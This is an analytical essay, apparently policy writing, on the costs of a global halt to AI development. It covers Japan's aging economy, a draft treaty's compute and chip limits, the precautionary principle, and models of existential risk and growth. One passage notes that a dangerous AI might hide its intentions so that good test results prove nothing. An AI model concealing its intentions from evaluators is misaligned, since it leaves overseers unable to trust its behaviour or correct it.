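Output per working-age adult includes what people over 65 produce but leaves them out of the population it is divided by. About a quarter of Japanese over 65 were in the labor force in 2019, the same share as in 1991, so Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues argue that older workers can't explain Japan's good performance. But Japan has many more people over 65 than it did in 1991, so the same share amounts to many more workers. When the three economists raise the upper limit of working age to 69, growth drops to 1.21 percent a year in Japan and 1.58 percent in the United States, and the gap widens from 0.26 to 0.37 percentage points.

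Japan is an exception to their claim that countries compare in roughly the same way by output per worker. Its output per worker grew less than half as fast as America's, mainly because the average Japanese worker now works about 16 percent fewer hours than in 1991. Japan's growth in output per hour, which accounts for this, is again close to that of the United States.

At the seminar, the economist John Cochrane objected that no single measure is correct for every purpose. He said output per hour is the right measure of how productive workers are, but a country that wants to know how many aircraft carriers it can afford should look at total output. Fernández-Villaverde agreed, and the paper says that total output matters for public debt and output per person for the resources available to each inhabitant. Japan's record is therefore good evidence that workers in an aging society can keep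 getting more productive. But their ability to support everyone else depends on output per person, which grew less than half as fast in Japan as in the United States.

Growth rates also don't measure how rich a country is. Americans are still much richer than the Japanese, even per working-age adult. In the Hoover interview, Fernández-Villaverde said that Japan and Western Europe should be able to adopt American technology after ten or fifteen years, and that their failure to catch up shows something is deeply wrong with their economies. Some of the apparent effect of aging may therefore come from problems that a younger Japan would also have had.

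### The crash, deflation and demography

Share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s, and Japanese banks were left holding loans that borrowers could not repay. Deflation followed in the late 1990s, and inflation averaged minus 0.3 percent over the next 15 years, according to *Price dynamics in Japan over the past 25 years* (Uchida, 2024). Uchida, a deputy governor of the Bank of Japan, writes that the economy had both a declining growth trend and a chronic shortage of demand. Central banks normally respond to weak demand by cutting interest rates, but rates can't go far below zero because people can hold cash instead. When prices fall by 0.3 percent a year, even a zero-interest loan costs the borrower 0.3 percent in real terms.

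Many economists blamed the Bank of Japan for doing too little. Fernández-Villaverde told Works in Progress that one distinguished colleague thought better monetary policy would have made Japan 70 percent richer, which Fernández-Villaverde called "absolutely crazy". That gain would have required about 1.8 points of extra growth every year for thirty years. By contrast, the bank estimated that its large-scale easing, a program of buying bonds and other assets, raised output by 1.3 to 1.8 percent, according to investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024). The bank was judging its own work, so it had little reason to underestimate the effect.

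Japan's growth has stayed slow since prices began rising again, which suggests that deflation was not the main problem. *On the Brink of Four Lost Decades* summarizes a commentary by Momma Kazuo, a former assistant governor of the Bank of Japan, who dates the end of deflation to 2024 but sees no return to growth. The OECD's *Japan needs to boost productivity and labour supply to address demographic pressures* (2026) puts growth at 1.2 percent in 2025 and forecasts 0.7 percent for 2026.

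The timing of Japan's slowdown helps to separate the effects of the crash from those of demography. From 1991 to 2007, output per working-age adult grew by 1.43 percent a year in Japan and 2.02 percent in the United States. From 2008 to 2019, it grew by 1.49 percent in Japan and 1.34 percent in the United States, which was then recovering from its own financial crisis. Japan fell behind by this measure only in the earlier period, as one would expect if the crash was responsible. Meanwhile, the decline in Japan's working-age population sped up from 0.28 percent a year in the earlier period to 0.90 percent in the later one. Weak demand therefore explains much of Japan's poor performance in the 1990s, but most of the slow growth in total output since then is due to demography.

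The slump did not cause this shrinkage, since nearly all of the working-age adults in these figures were born before the crash. The later period is evidence against the idea that aging makes workers less productive, because growth per working-age adult held up while the workforce shrank three times as fast. This evidence is not conclusive, since Japan may have still been recovering from the crash, which could have hidden some harm from aging.

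### How Japan adapted

In 2004, Japan changed its public pensions so that benefits adjust to demographic change. If the number of workers fell by 1 percent a year while the number of pensioners stayed the same, keeping contribution rates steady in this way would lower the average pension by about 18 percent relative to wages after twenty years. Fernández-Villaverde cites projections by the economist Selahattin Imrohoroglu showing that the reform left the system in very good shape for the next 75 years. Japan made the change without a political crisis, though pensioners paid for much of it.

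More women and older people worked. The number of workers per working-age adult rose by about 23 percent between 1991 and 2019, but the average worker worked 16 percent fewer hours, so total hours per working-age adult rose by only about 4 percent. The OECD notes that a high share of women and older workers are in non-regular jobs, which include part-time and temporary work, and thinks Japan could make better use of these workers. Japan also long admitted few foreign workers by the standards of rich countries, and the OECD recommends policies to attract and integrate them.

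Companies have bought machines to make up for a shortage of workers. Business investment rose by 1.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 even though the economy shrank, and a government official attributed the increase to labor-saving equipment, digitalization and AI.

Public debt looks like the most dangerous part of Japan's record. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2026) puts it at 207 percent of GDP in 2025, down from 228 percent in 2022, and expects it to fall to 193 percent in 2031. Japan has avoided a debt crisis partly because it owes most of this debt to domestic lenders. In September 2024, the Bank of Japan alone held more than half of all government bonds, according to Arab News' *Economists see BOJ's policy review as insufficient* (2024).

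The debt ratio has fallen recently even though the government still runs deficits. Financial News (2026) quotes the IMF's explanation that the economy, measured in current prices, has been growing faster than the interest rate on the debt. Much of that growth was inflation, which came at the expense of people who had lent to the government at low rates.

This advantage may not last. The Bank of Japan kept its main interest rate at 1.25 percent in October 2026 and is reducing its holdings (Gehrke, 2026, *BOJ Holds Policy Rate at 1.25%, Doubles Down on Balance Sheet Unwinding*). In late November, the government was paying about 2.6 percent on new ten-year bonds (Gehrke, 2026, *JGB 10-Year Yields Slip Toward 2.6% as 40-Year Yields Lag*). With real growth of 0.5 percent and inflation of 2 percent, the economy would grow by about 2.5 percent a year in nominal terms, slightly less than the interest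 rate on those bonds. The IMF expects the debt ratio to start rising again from 2035 as Japan spends more on interest and on care for old people.

### Is Japan the best case?

Fernández-Villaverde thinks Japan may be the best that other aging countries can hope for, because the Japanese agree on a great deal and are willing to sacrifice for the future. Several countries face an even steeper decline. In his slides, he roughly estimates a country's long-run population by multiplying its current annual births by a life expectancy of 85. If births stayed constant, Japan would have about 57 million people, or 46 percent of its present population, and South Korea would have 19.5 million, or 38 percent. China, which had nine million births in 2023, would have about 765 million people, a little more than half of its present population. It is also much poorer than Japan was when Japan's workforce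 began to shrink.

South Korea's very low birth rates began later than Japan's, so Fernández-Villaverde expects the problems to arrive there in the 2030s. But he thinks South Korea, like Japan, will muddle through. He is less optimistic about Mexico, Spain and Italy, where he doubts governments could win support for anything like Japan's 2004 pension reform.

### What the whole world could not copy

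Japan has less than 2 percent of the world's people, and its companies can use discoveries made anywhere, so a shrinking Japanese workforce does little to slow the arrival of new technology there. If the whole world's research workforce shrank, there would be no outside source of ideas. In the earlier example of researchers declining by 1 percent a year, new ideas raised productivity by 26 percent over forty years, or about 0.6 percent a year. Japan's falling share of working-age people reduced its annual growth per person by about the same amount. A world that combined the two would have almost no growth per person, which is stagnation in the strict sense. This is closer to a bad case than a forecast, because more capital per worker, later retirement and wider use of existing AI would all raise growth.

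Trade also helped Japan, because its companies could sell abroad when demand at home was weak. Its goods exports are worth roughly 15 percent of GDP. The world as a whole could not make up for weak demand this way, since it has no foreign customers.

Japanese savers could also invest in countries with younger populations. In 2025, Japan imported slightly more goods than it exported, yet it had a current-account surplus of 4.6 percent of GDP, meaning it earned that much more from abroad than it paid out. The surplus comes largely from interest and dividends on past foreign investments, and it helps support an aging country. If all countries aged at once, they could not all live off income from one another or make up for missing workers through immigration. Fernández-Villaverde says that Japan and South Korea have been able to borrow cheaply partly because real interest rates are low worldwide,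 and that this could change within twenty years as the rest of the world ages.

Countries will not all age at the same time, however. India and much of Africa will still have growing workforces for part of a forty-year halt, and could supply aging countries with researchers, customers and borrowers, much as the rest of the world has done for Japan. They could do much less of this by the end of a sixty-year halt, when even the UN expects the world's population to be shrinking.

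## Effects of AI restrictions on computing and on other technologies

A world that halted AI development would rely more on progress in computing, medicine and other fields, because it would have no advanced AI and nowhere to import technology from. Opponents of a halt fear that the restrictions would slow those fields too.

A rule meant for advanced AI could also restrict other technology, such as weather models. A halt could set a precedent too, since politicians who had banned one technology for fear of a catastrophe might find it easier to ban another. Finally, the ban could remain in place after the danger had passed.

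### What the training limits would catch

The two main training limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and required approval above 10²², apply to every kind of AI unless officials grant an exemption. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it could include spellcheckers.

Scientists usually report training compute in chip-days. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100 chips, running at half their top speed with 8-bit numbers, would reach 10²² FLOP, the approval threshold, in 7.3 days. That is about 117 H100-days, and the ban begins at about 11,700. Scientific models often use more precise numbers and run less efficiently, so converting their chip-days at this rate probably overstates their FLOP, perhaps by a factor of two or more.

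Weather models are a good test because they are useful, harmless and fairly large. The table takes its figures for training compute from three papers. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution with two-sided transport attention* (2026) introduces a model called ASTRA, *U-Cast* (2026) compares several older models, and *Building Machine Learning Limited Area Models* (2025) covers regional forecasts. The H200 and GH200 chips do arithmetic about as fast as an H100.

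| Weather model | Training | Compared with the approval threshold | Compared with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | 19 H200-days | 0.16 times | 0.2% |
| AIFS-CRPS, coarse version | 256 H100-days | 2.2 times | 2% |
| COSMO regional model | 277 GH200-days | 2.4 times | 2% |
| FourCastNet 3, main stage | 3,328 H100-days | 28 times | 28% |

None of these models comes close to being banned, and better models need not be larger. ASTRA had smaller errors than GenCast, a leading earlier model, in 77 percent of comparisons across regions, variables and forecast lengths.

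Weather services could also keep using their existing AI models. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) notes that Google's GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in about a minute on one chip, while a conventional forecast takes half an hour on 128 computers.

The approval process would be a greater burden than the ban. Before training a model like FourCastNet 3, a developer would have to submit all the code, give officials supervised access to the data, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom could refuse. A drug company might well hesitate to show its data to officials who share information with a rival country, despite the draft's rules against leaks.

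Developers of these larger models would also have to use techniques from an approved list. ASTRA relies on a new form of attention, the operation at the core of the transformer. If its developers wanted to train a much larger version, officials would first have to approve the technique. If the technique also made general-purpose models much cheaper to train, the treaty might restrict research on it. Narrow AI uses many methods from general AI (GenCast uses a transformer too), so a ban on better general methods would slow some narrow work that the treaty explicitly encourages.

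### Drug discovery and biology

Most AI models in biology are small. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 recent models, nearly half of them for designing proteins or small molecules such as drugs. The training computation that developers reported ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Universities built most of the models, and Epoch AI thinks a lack of good data holds the field back more than a lack of computing.

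At least one important model is over the limit. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, can interpret and design DNA. According to *Genome-scale generative biology* (2026), it has 40 billion parameters and learned from more than nine trillion letters of genetic code. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the amount of data:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

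Training Evo 2 took more than twice the compute the ban would allow. Biologists could keep using the model, but they could add at most 10²³ FLOP of further training, about 5 percent of the original amount.

A fixed limit would also affect more models over time. Epoch AI found that the computation used for the largest protein language models was growing 3.7-fold a year, and that for specialized models such as AlphaFold it was growing 2.2-fold. At those rates, a developer who uses 10²³ FLOP today would reach the limit in less than two years with a protein language model and in about three with a specialized model.

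Officials could exempt medical models, but they might not want to. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* notes that an earlier American executive order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences, 10²³ FLOP, than for other AI. Some of these models could help people design dangerous viruses, and only 3.2 percent of the biological models in the newer database have any documented safeguards. Some of the lost biology research might therefore be work that governments ought to restrict anyway.

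### Supercomputers, games and chip research

The treaty's rules on chips would affect more people than its limits on training. The treaty would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, which is about what a well-funded university lab has, according to MIRI. A lab with more would have to declare its chips, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any of them. Even broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. Some labs would have to move their chips to a monitored data center and use them remotely. This would be a nuisance, but many researchers already rent chips and use them remotely.

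The restrictions would be harder on supercomputers, because the draft covers "every supercomputer", even one that mostly simulates galaxies or the climate. Some supercomputers both run simulations and train AI models. Argonne National Laboratory, for example, trained an AI weather model on its Aurora supercomputer (*AERIS*, 2025).

To prevent secret training, officials could slow the connections between chips, because training a model requires much faster connections than running one. But conventional simulations also need fast connections. In a weather simulation, for example, each chip may model one part of the atmosphere and have to exchange results with its neighbors at every step. A speed limit that ruled out AI training could therefore severely slow weather forecasting. The draft lets officials choose different methods for different sites, so they could leave a forecasting center's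 connections alone if they had another way to check what its machines were doing. Otherwise, the owners would have to switch the chips off.

The draft would not restrict ordinary gamers. An H100 has the computing power of three to ten consumer PCs, so it would take 48 to 160 PCs to reach the limit of 16 H100s. However, the draft also covers any cluster of chips with 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is the total for forty of the best gaming cards at 32 gigabytes each. A large internet café might therefore need to be inspected, and a company that streams games from its own data centers almost certainly would.

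The ban on chip research would probably do the most damage outside AI. It covers the design of AI chips and "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components". Factories use some of the same processes to make AI chips and phone chips, so a ban on improving those processes would also hold back phones, laptops and scientific instruments. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring AI chip production would have little effect on other products because inspectors can easily tell an AI chip from a phone chip. This is a good argument about monitoring, but it doesn't apply to the ban on research. If the price of computing would otherwise have halved every three years, twenty years without progress would leave computing about 100 times as expensive as it could have been.

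Scher and colleagues hope their research restrictions will have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but this is hard to believe for chipmaking. A narrower treaty could restrict the design of AI chips while allowing manufacturing to improve, but inspectors would then have to worry about more powerful consumer hardware.

Countries outside the treaty would lose much more. Members would need permission to sell them any chip made with a process of 28 nanometers or finer, including non-AI chips. Phones and many cars contain such chips, and chipmakers introduced the 28-nanometer process more than a decade ago. The draft also leaves open a future ban on research into other routes to AI. It gives connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, as an example, so a ban could restrict part of neuroscience.

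All these rules might have to get stricter over time. Suppose the research ban stopped nine tenths of the progress in algorithms, so that ten years brought the threefold saving in computation that one year brings now. The computation needed for a given capability would still fall ninefold in twenty years and 81-fold in forty. To stay as safe as it was at the start, the treaty would have to lower its limit from sixteen H100s to fewer than two after twenty years, and to a fifth of one after forty. A fifth of an H100 is about one gaming PC, so a halt that spares ordinary computing in its first decade might have to restrict it within forty years. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable and doubt that it is possible.

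*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have threatened progress in most other technologies. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of a halt that leaves existing AI in use. Such a halt would be closer to a law that let everyone install electric lights and motors but froze their designs, which would still have caused large losses by 1920.

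### How much computing goes to training

A halt would idle some of the world's AI chips, but probably not most of them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $3 billion on computing for training in 2024, $1 billion on computing for research and $1.8 billion on running models for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and development and serving users in 2025. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running its models that year, according to figures Epoch AI compiled from news reports.

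Epoch AI found that the training runs that produce finished models account for a small share of research and development computing at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest goes to experiments and other development work, some of which the treaty's research rules would also stop.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. If half of their computing went to research and development, stopping that work would free at most a quarter of the world's supply. Hospitals, universities and users of existing models could rent the freed chips, so computing would probably become cheaper for them at first. Later it could become scarcer, because AI chips last only a few years and the treaty would let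 its council limit production of new ones.

Past restrictions have had some costs, but on a much smaller scale. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The companies' shares fell by about 2.5 percent on average, a total loss of about $130 billion, and their profits and employment declined. These figures measure harm to companies that lost customers, not harm to science.

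In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Evidence of the effects is anecdotal. In a conversation published by the podcaster Liron Shapira, one speaker did not miss the new model because an older one was good enough, while the other had expected the new one to change how they worked. The episode lasted less than three weeks and older models stayed available, so it is weak evidence of what a twenty-year halt would do.

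### The precautionary principle

People who fear that a halt would set a precedent mostly fear the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a possible danger before anyone has proved that it is real. Governments adopted a weak form of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Almost everybody accepts this weak form, and most people follow it when they buy fire insurance.

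In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires people to stop an activity that might cause serious harm unless its supporters can show it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this forbids every option, including the precaution. Suppose a government bans nuclear power because reactors might melt down. Power companies may then burn more coal, whose smoke kills people, so the principle forbids coal as well. Doing without the electricity would also kill people, so the principle forbids that too. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice vivid or unfamiliar dangers and ignore the others.

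The objection applies to AI because nobody can show that either superintelligence or a forty-year halt is safe. However, Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle and defends special precautions against catastrophes of unknown probability, provided that the precautions do not create similar dangers. Supporters of a halt can therefore agree with him about most technologies and still make an exception for AI.

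Scher and colleagues write that bans are usually not the best way to handle dangerous technologies, and they base their case for this one on a chance of extinction that they think many experts put at around 10 percent. But their treaty would put the burden of proof on developers. Anyone who trained a model above the limits without authorization would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A future government could copy that rule without having the same reasons for it.

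### What happened in other fields

Nuclear power is probably the best-studied case of precaution causing harm. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that people heated their homes less as a result, and that this caused at least 1,280 additional deaths by 2014, more than the accident itself. Germany also closed many of its reactors. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) puts the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from coal killed about 1,100 more people each year.

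The evidence on genetically modified crops comes from farmers who were allowed to grow them. Klümper and Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*. On average, the crops raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, and reduced pesticide use by 37 percent. This suggests that countries that restrict the crops forgo real gains, though not necessarily gains this large, since the crops have spread where farmers expected to gain most.

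Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law removed about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones. They estimate that consumers' benefit from apps fell by about a third in the long run, not counting gains in privacy.

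All these studies measure losses within one field, and they are evidence that precaution can cause large ones. None tests whether restrictions on one technology led governments to restrict an unrelated one, so they provide hardly any evidence that precaution spreads to other fields.

There are some signs that restrictions on one technology spread to closely related ones. In 2018, the European Court of Justice ruled that Europe's 2001 law on genetically modified organisms also covers crops made with newer gene-editing methods. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States used its arms export rules to hold back civilian encryption until 1996. Their proposed AI treaty borrows from agreements on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and battleships. Diplomats could later borrow from an AI treaty in the same way to restrict synthetic biology.

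Countries that restrict one technology show only a weak tendency to restrict others. Europe restricts genetically modified crops but uses medicines made by modified bacteria. France opposes the crops but gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. The United States has regulated nuclear power strictly, but its farmers have planted modified crops almost everywhere they are useful. Where a government is cautious about several technologies, the cause may be its voters' general caution rather than one restriction leading to another. An AI halt might make it easier to ban risky biology or geoengineering, but the record gives little reason to expect a general retreat from technology.

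In *This time is always different*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people who feared big changes have often blocked them in some region for a while, and that this has on average gone badly for the region. His classic example is nuclear energy. When one reader replied that the United States has 94 operating reactors, Hanson answered that the potential was vastly larger.

Another reader made the more serious objection that when opponents of a change are right, they may win and the change never happens. The changes we can look back on would then be mostly good ones, making caution look more foolish than it was. Regional bans are also a poor guide to a global one, because other regions adopt the technology and show what it does, whereas a worldwide halt would leave no country to compare with. This weakens Hanson's evidence, but it also means that people under a global halt would find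 it harder to notice if the halt were a mistake.

### A ban that outlasts its reason

Some opponents of a long pause think it could become permanent even if nobody intended that. Governments could extend a temporary ban repeatedly. In March 2011, Germany suspended its oldest reactors for three months, soon decided to give up nuclear power, and closed its last reactors in 2023. Regulators can also require so much that a legal technology becomes impractical. Building a nuclear plant is legal in the United States, yet the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

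A ban on AI could be especially hard to lift. A dangerous system might hide its intentions, so good test results would never prove that the next system was safe. Workers whose jobs the ban protected would want to keep it. And if chips and algorithms kept improving during the ban, capabilities could jump as soon as governments lifted the restrictions, so each year of waiting would make lifting them more frightening. The MIRI treaty would reduce this last problem by also restricting research, but it would require more surveillance.

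Other moratoriums have ended quickly. In 1974, biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference the next year and resumed the experiments. In 2014, the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, then allowed them again in 2017. In both cases, people could specify precautions for laboratories to follow, such as sealed rooms for the riskiest work. Nobody knows what the equivalent for superintelligence would be. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the ban are easier to meet than a requirement for proof, but they leave a lot open to dispute.

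The proposed treaty has no end date, and its reviews every three years may not do much to end the ban once it is unnecessary. Only the United States and China would initially sit on the council that can change the treaty, and each would have a veto. If the danger had passed and each government independently had an even chance of accepting this at each review, both would agree at one review in four. On average, the ban would last about twelve years longer than necessary, and there would be a 6 percent chance that it was still in force after thirty years. Governments tend to stick to their positions, so the real chance of a very long overrun would be higher.

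With an expiry date, the ban would end by default unless both countries voted to continue it. That protects against inertia, but either country could end the halt by refusing to renew it, even if superintelligence was still very dangerous. Companies would also stockpile chips and plans for the day the halt ended. Nor would an expiry date guarantee that the halt ended. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A better compromise might be a limit on training that rises on a fixed schedule unless both governments agree to hold it down, similar to the ceiling that the two countries raise together in Plan A.

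A country that thought the ban had lasted too long could not escape it by leaving the treaty. Before leaving, it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to develop superintelligence, the remaining members could still act against it, with military force as a last resort.

Exemptions would reduce the harm from a long halt, but could also make it last longer. If exempt medical models produced new drugs, fewer patients would campaign to end the halt.

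A halt that depends on decades of cooperation between the United States and China seems more likely to end too early than too late. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. The chance of a permanent ban is probably small, but that chance matters a great deal to people who regard permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in itself.

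## Whether stagnation raises the long-run risk of catastrophe

People who say that stagnation endangers humanity's future may mean that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died of it, or that a stagnant world is more likely to go extinct, for example in an engineered pandemic. A forty-year halt could raise the chance of extinction while it lasted, but it would amount to permanent stagnation only if it were never lifted.

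### Permanent stagnation

Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, quoted in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, covers both extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential. Permanent stagnation fits this definition because people would never develop most of the technology that is possible, even if they survived and lived comfortably. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

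In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) define a catastrophe as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. A pleasant world that kept the technology of 2026 forever would not meet this definition, but they argue that it would eventually suffer a catastrophe.

*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that civilization would stagnate forever without advanced AI, and that a pause makes such a future more likely. Even if the first claim is true, a forty-year halt only postpones advanced AI. If humanity lasts a million years, as a typical mammal species does, forty years is 0.004 percent of that time.

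A temporary halt risks becoming permanent. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes one way this could happen. Leaders who can entrench themselves for a short time may use that time to entrench themselves for longer. An agency that had inspected every large data center for forty years would presumably be harder to abolish than a new one.

### The area under the hazard curve

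The hazard rate is the chance per year of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If it stays at 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 96 percent chance of surviving forty years, a 90 percent chance of surviving a century and a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. Its chance of surviving ten thousand years is about 1 in 22,000.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw the hazard rate as a curve over time and call the area under it cumulative risk, *X*. The chance of surviving forever is then

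survival = e^(−*X*)

This is above zero only if *X* is finite, so the hazard rate has to fall towards zero fast enough. A world stuck at any positive hazard rate keeps adding to *X* and cannot survive forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard rate was perhaps much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if they repeated the century often enough, one would presumably end in war.

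In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. This is state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Suppose technology must pass through an early stage with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a later stage with a hazard of 0.2 percent a year before the world becomes safe.

| Path | Years in early stage | Years in later stage | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
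|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress | 50 | 50 | 0.150 | 86% |
| Progress twice as fast | 25 | 25 | 0.075 | 93% |
| 40-year freeze in early stage | 90 | 50 | 0.190 | 83% |
| 40-year freeze in later stage | 50 | 90 | 0.230 | 79% |

People in the faster world reach the more dangerous stage 25 years sooner, so progress would look reckless to them at the time, but they spend less time in danger overall. If that stage never ended, speed would make no difference, because everyone would eventually die on every path.

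A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), concludes from this work that pausing merely prolongs exposure to danger. That is correct about a permanent freeze of all technology, but a temporary halt on AI also postpones any danger from AI itself, which this simple model does not treat separately.

### How wealth could buy safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect technology to become safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who decides how much of society's potential consumption to give up for safety, by paying for pandemic detection or banning risky products, for example.

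In their simulation, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard if people consume everything they can. Halving the share they consume cuts the hazard to a quarter. A society that doubles its potential consumption and spends the whole increase on safety therefore consumes as much as before and faces half the hazard.

Richer people have more reason to make this choice, because an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them and they have a better life to lose. At first the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner spends more and more, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality follows the same pattern. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if each doubling of consumption adds less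 to people's well-being than the one before. If every doubling added the same amount, the planner would never cut risk fast enough.

In one model, the annual risk of existential catastrophe is set to be 0.1 percent today and to peak in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is then about 65 percent, and suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

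The same numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much a halt would lower the chance of survival. If all technology froze for forty years at today's hazard, cumulative risk would rise by 0.04 and the chance of survival would fall from 65 to about 62.5 percent. If growth instead halved from 2 to 1 percent a year for forty years, the chance would fall to about 63.4 percent. In an early draft of the same work, Aschenbrenner (2019) warned that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. A loss of this size is serious when everyone's survival is at stake, but a supporter of a halt who fears a 10 percent risk from AI might well accept it.

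In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, civilization can survive in the long run without exponential growth, but not if growth is very slow. With the numbers in their simulation, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time. In the earlier example of a world with a constant number of researchers, knowledge eventually grew only with the cube root of time. If both models were right, that world would keep getting richer but would still perish, though probably not for centuries.

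Their argument about wealth also depends on governments paying for safety. In the long run of the simulation, the share of potential output that people consume falls by 1.2 percent a year, so within a century of that decline they would be giving up more than two thirds of potential output. Ord estimated that the world actually spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true figure is much higher, because regulation costs money too and many safety measures also have other purposes. Even so, spending would have to rise a great deal. In *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, Charles Jones found that the best level of spending against AI risk alone averaged more than 8 percent of GDP across his simulations.

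There is some evidence that rich societies shift towards safety. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that health has taken a growing share of both research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with American safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But health care mostly protects the people who pay for it, whereas protection against extinction benefits the whole world, so every country has a reason to let others pay.

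### Speeding up one technology ahead of its safeguards

All these results assume that technology speeds up or slows down as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safeguards improve at their own pace. The hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safeguard factor, which falls with the square of time no matter how fast technology advances. The safeguard might be an inspection system that takes diplomats decades to negotiate.

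If technology grows with the square root of time, the hazard falls quickly enough for cumulative risk to stay finite. If technology speeds up and grows with time to the power of 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of time. Cumulative risk then grows without limit, and the chance of surviving forever drops to zero.

Supporters of a halt can reasonably say that AI is like this, because companies are improving capabilities faster than anyone is learning to control them. A halt that held back capabilities while alignment research continued would move in the safer direction. But alignment research might slow down without more capable models to study, and a halt that also restricted chips would delay some technologies that protect people.

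The forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* raises a different objection. If the world is fairly safe now and must pass through a very dangerous period to reach lasting safety, stopping might be better than continuing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model supports this in one case. If people value extra consumption so much that they never spend enough on safety, catastrophe is eventually certain, but a society that stops at a low-risk level of technology may last far longer than one that keeps growing. With a hazard of 0.01 percent a year, the society that stops would last ten thousand years on average.

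### Which kind of risk AI poses

Transition risk arises once, when people move to a new technology. If a laboratory creates a virus with a 1 percent chance of escaping and killing everyone, the risk is 1 percent whether it creates the virus this year or in 2066, provided it takes the same precautions. In slides presented in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give another example, which is building an AI with unknown but immediate effects.

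If all risk comes from dangerous experiments, complete stagnation is the safest path because nobody ever performs them. Slowing down doesn't change the cumulative risk if each discovery carries a fixed risk and people eventually make all the discoveries. It reduces risk if discoveries are more dangerous when people make many at once. It may increase risk if one set of precautions, such as testing sewage for new viruses, can guard against the dangers of several experiments at once.

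Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a revised version of their paper that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". In a passage that 2PM reproduces, they explain that transition risk can cap this rate, but the rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. They mean growth in technology as a whole, some of which could continue in a world that halted AI.

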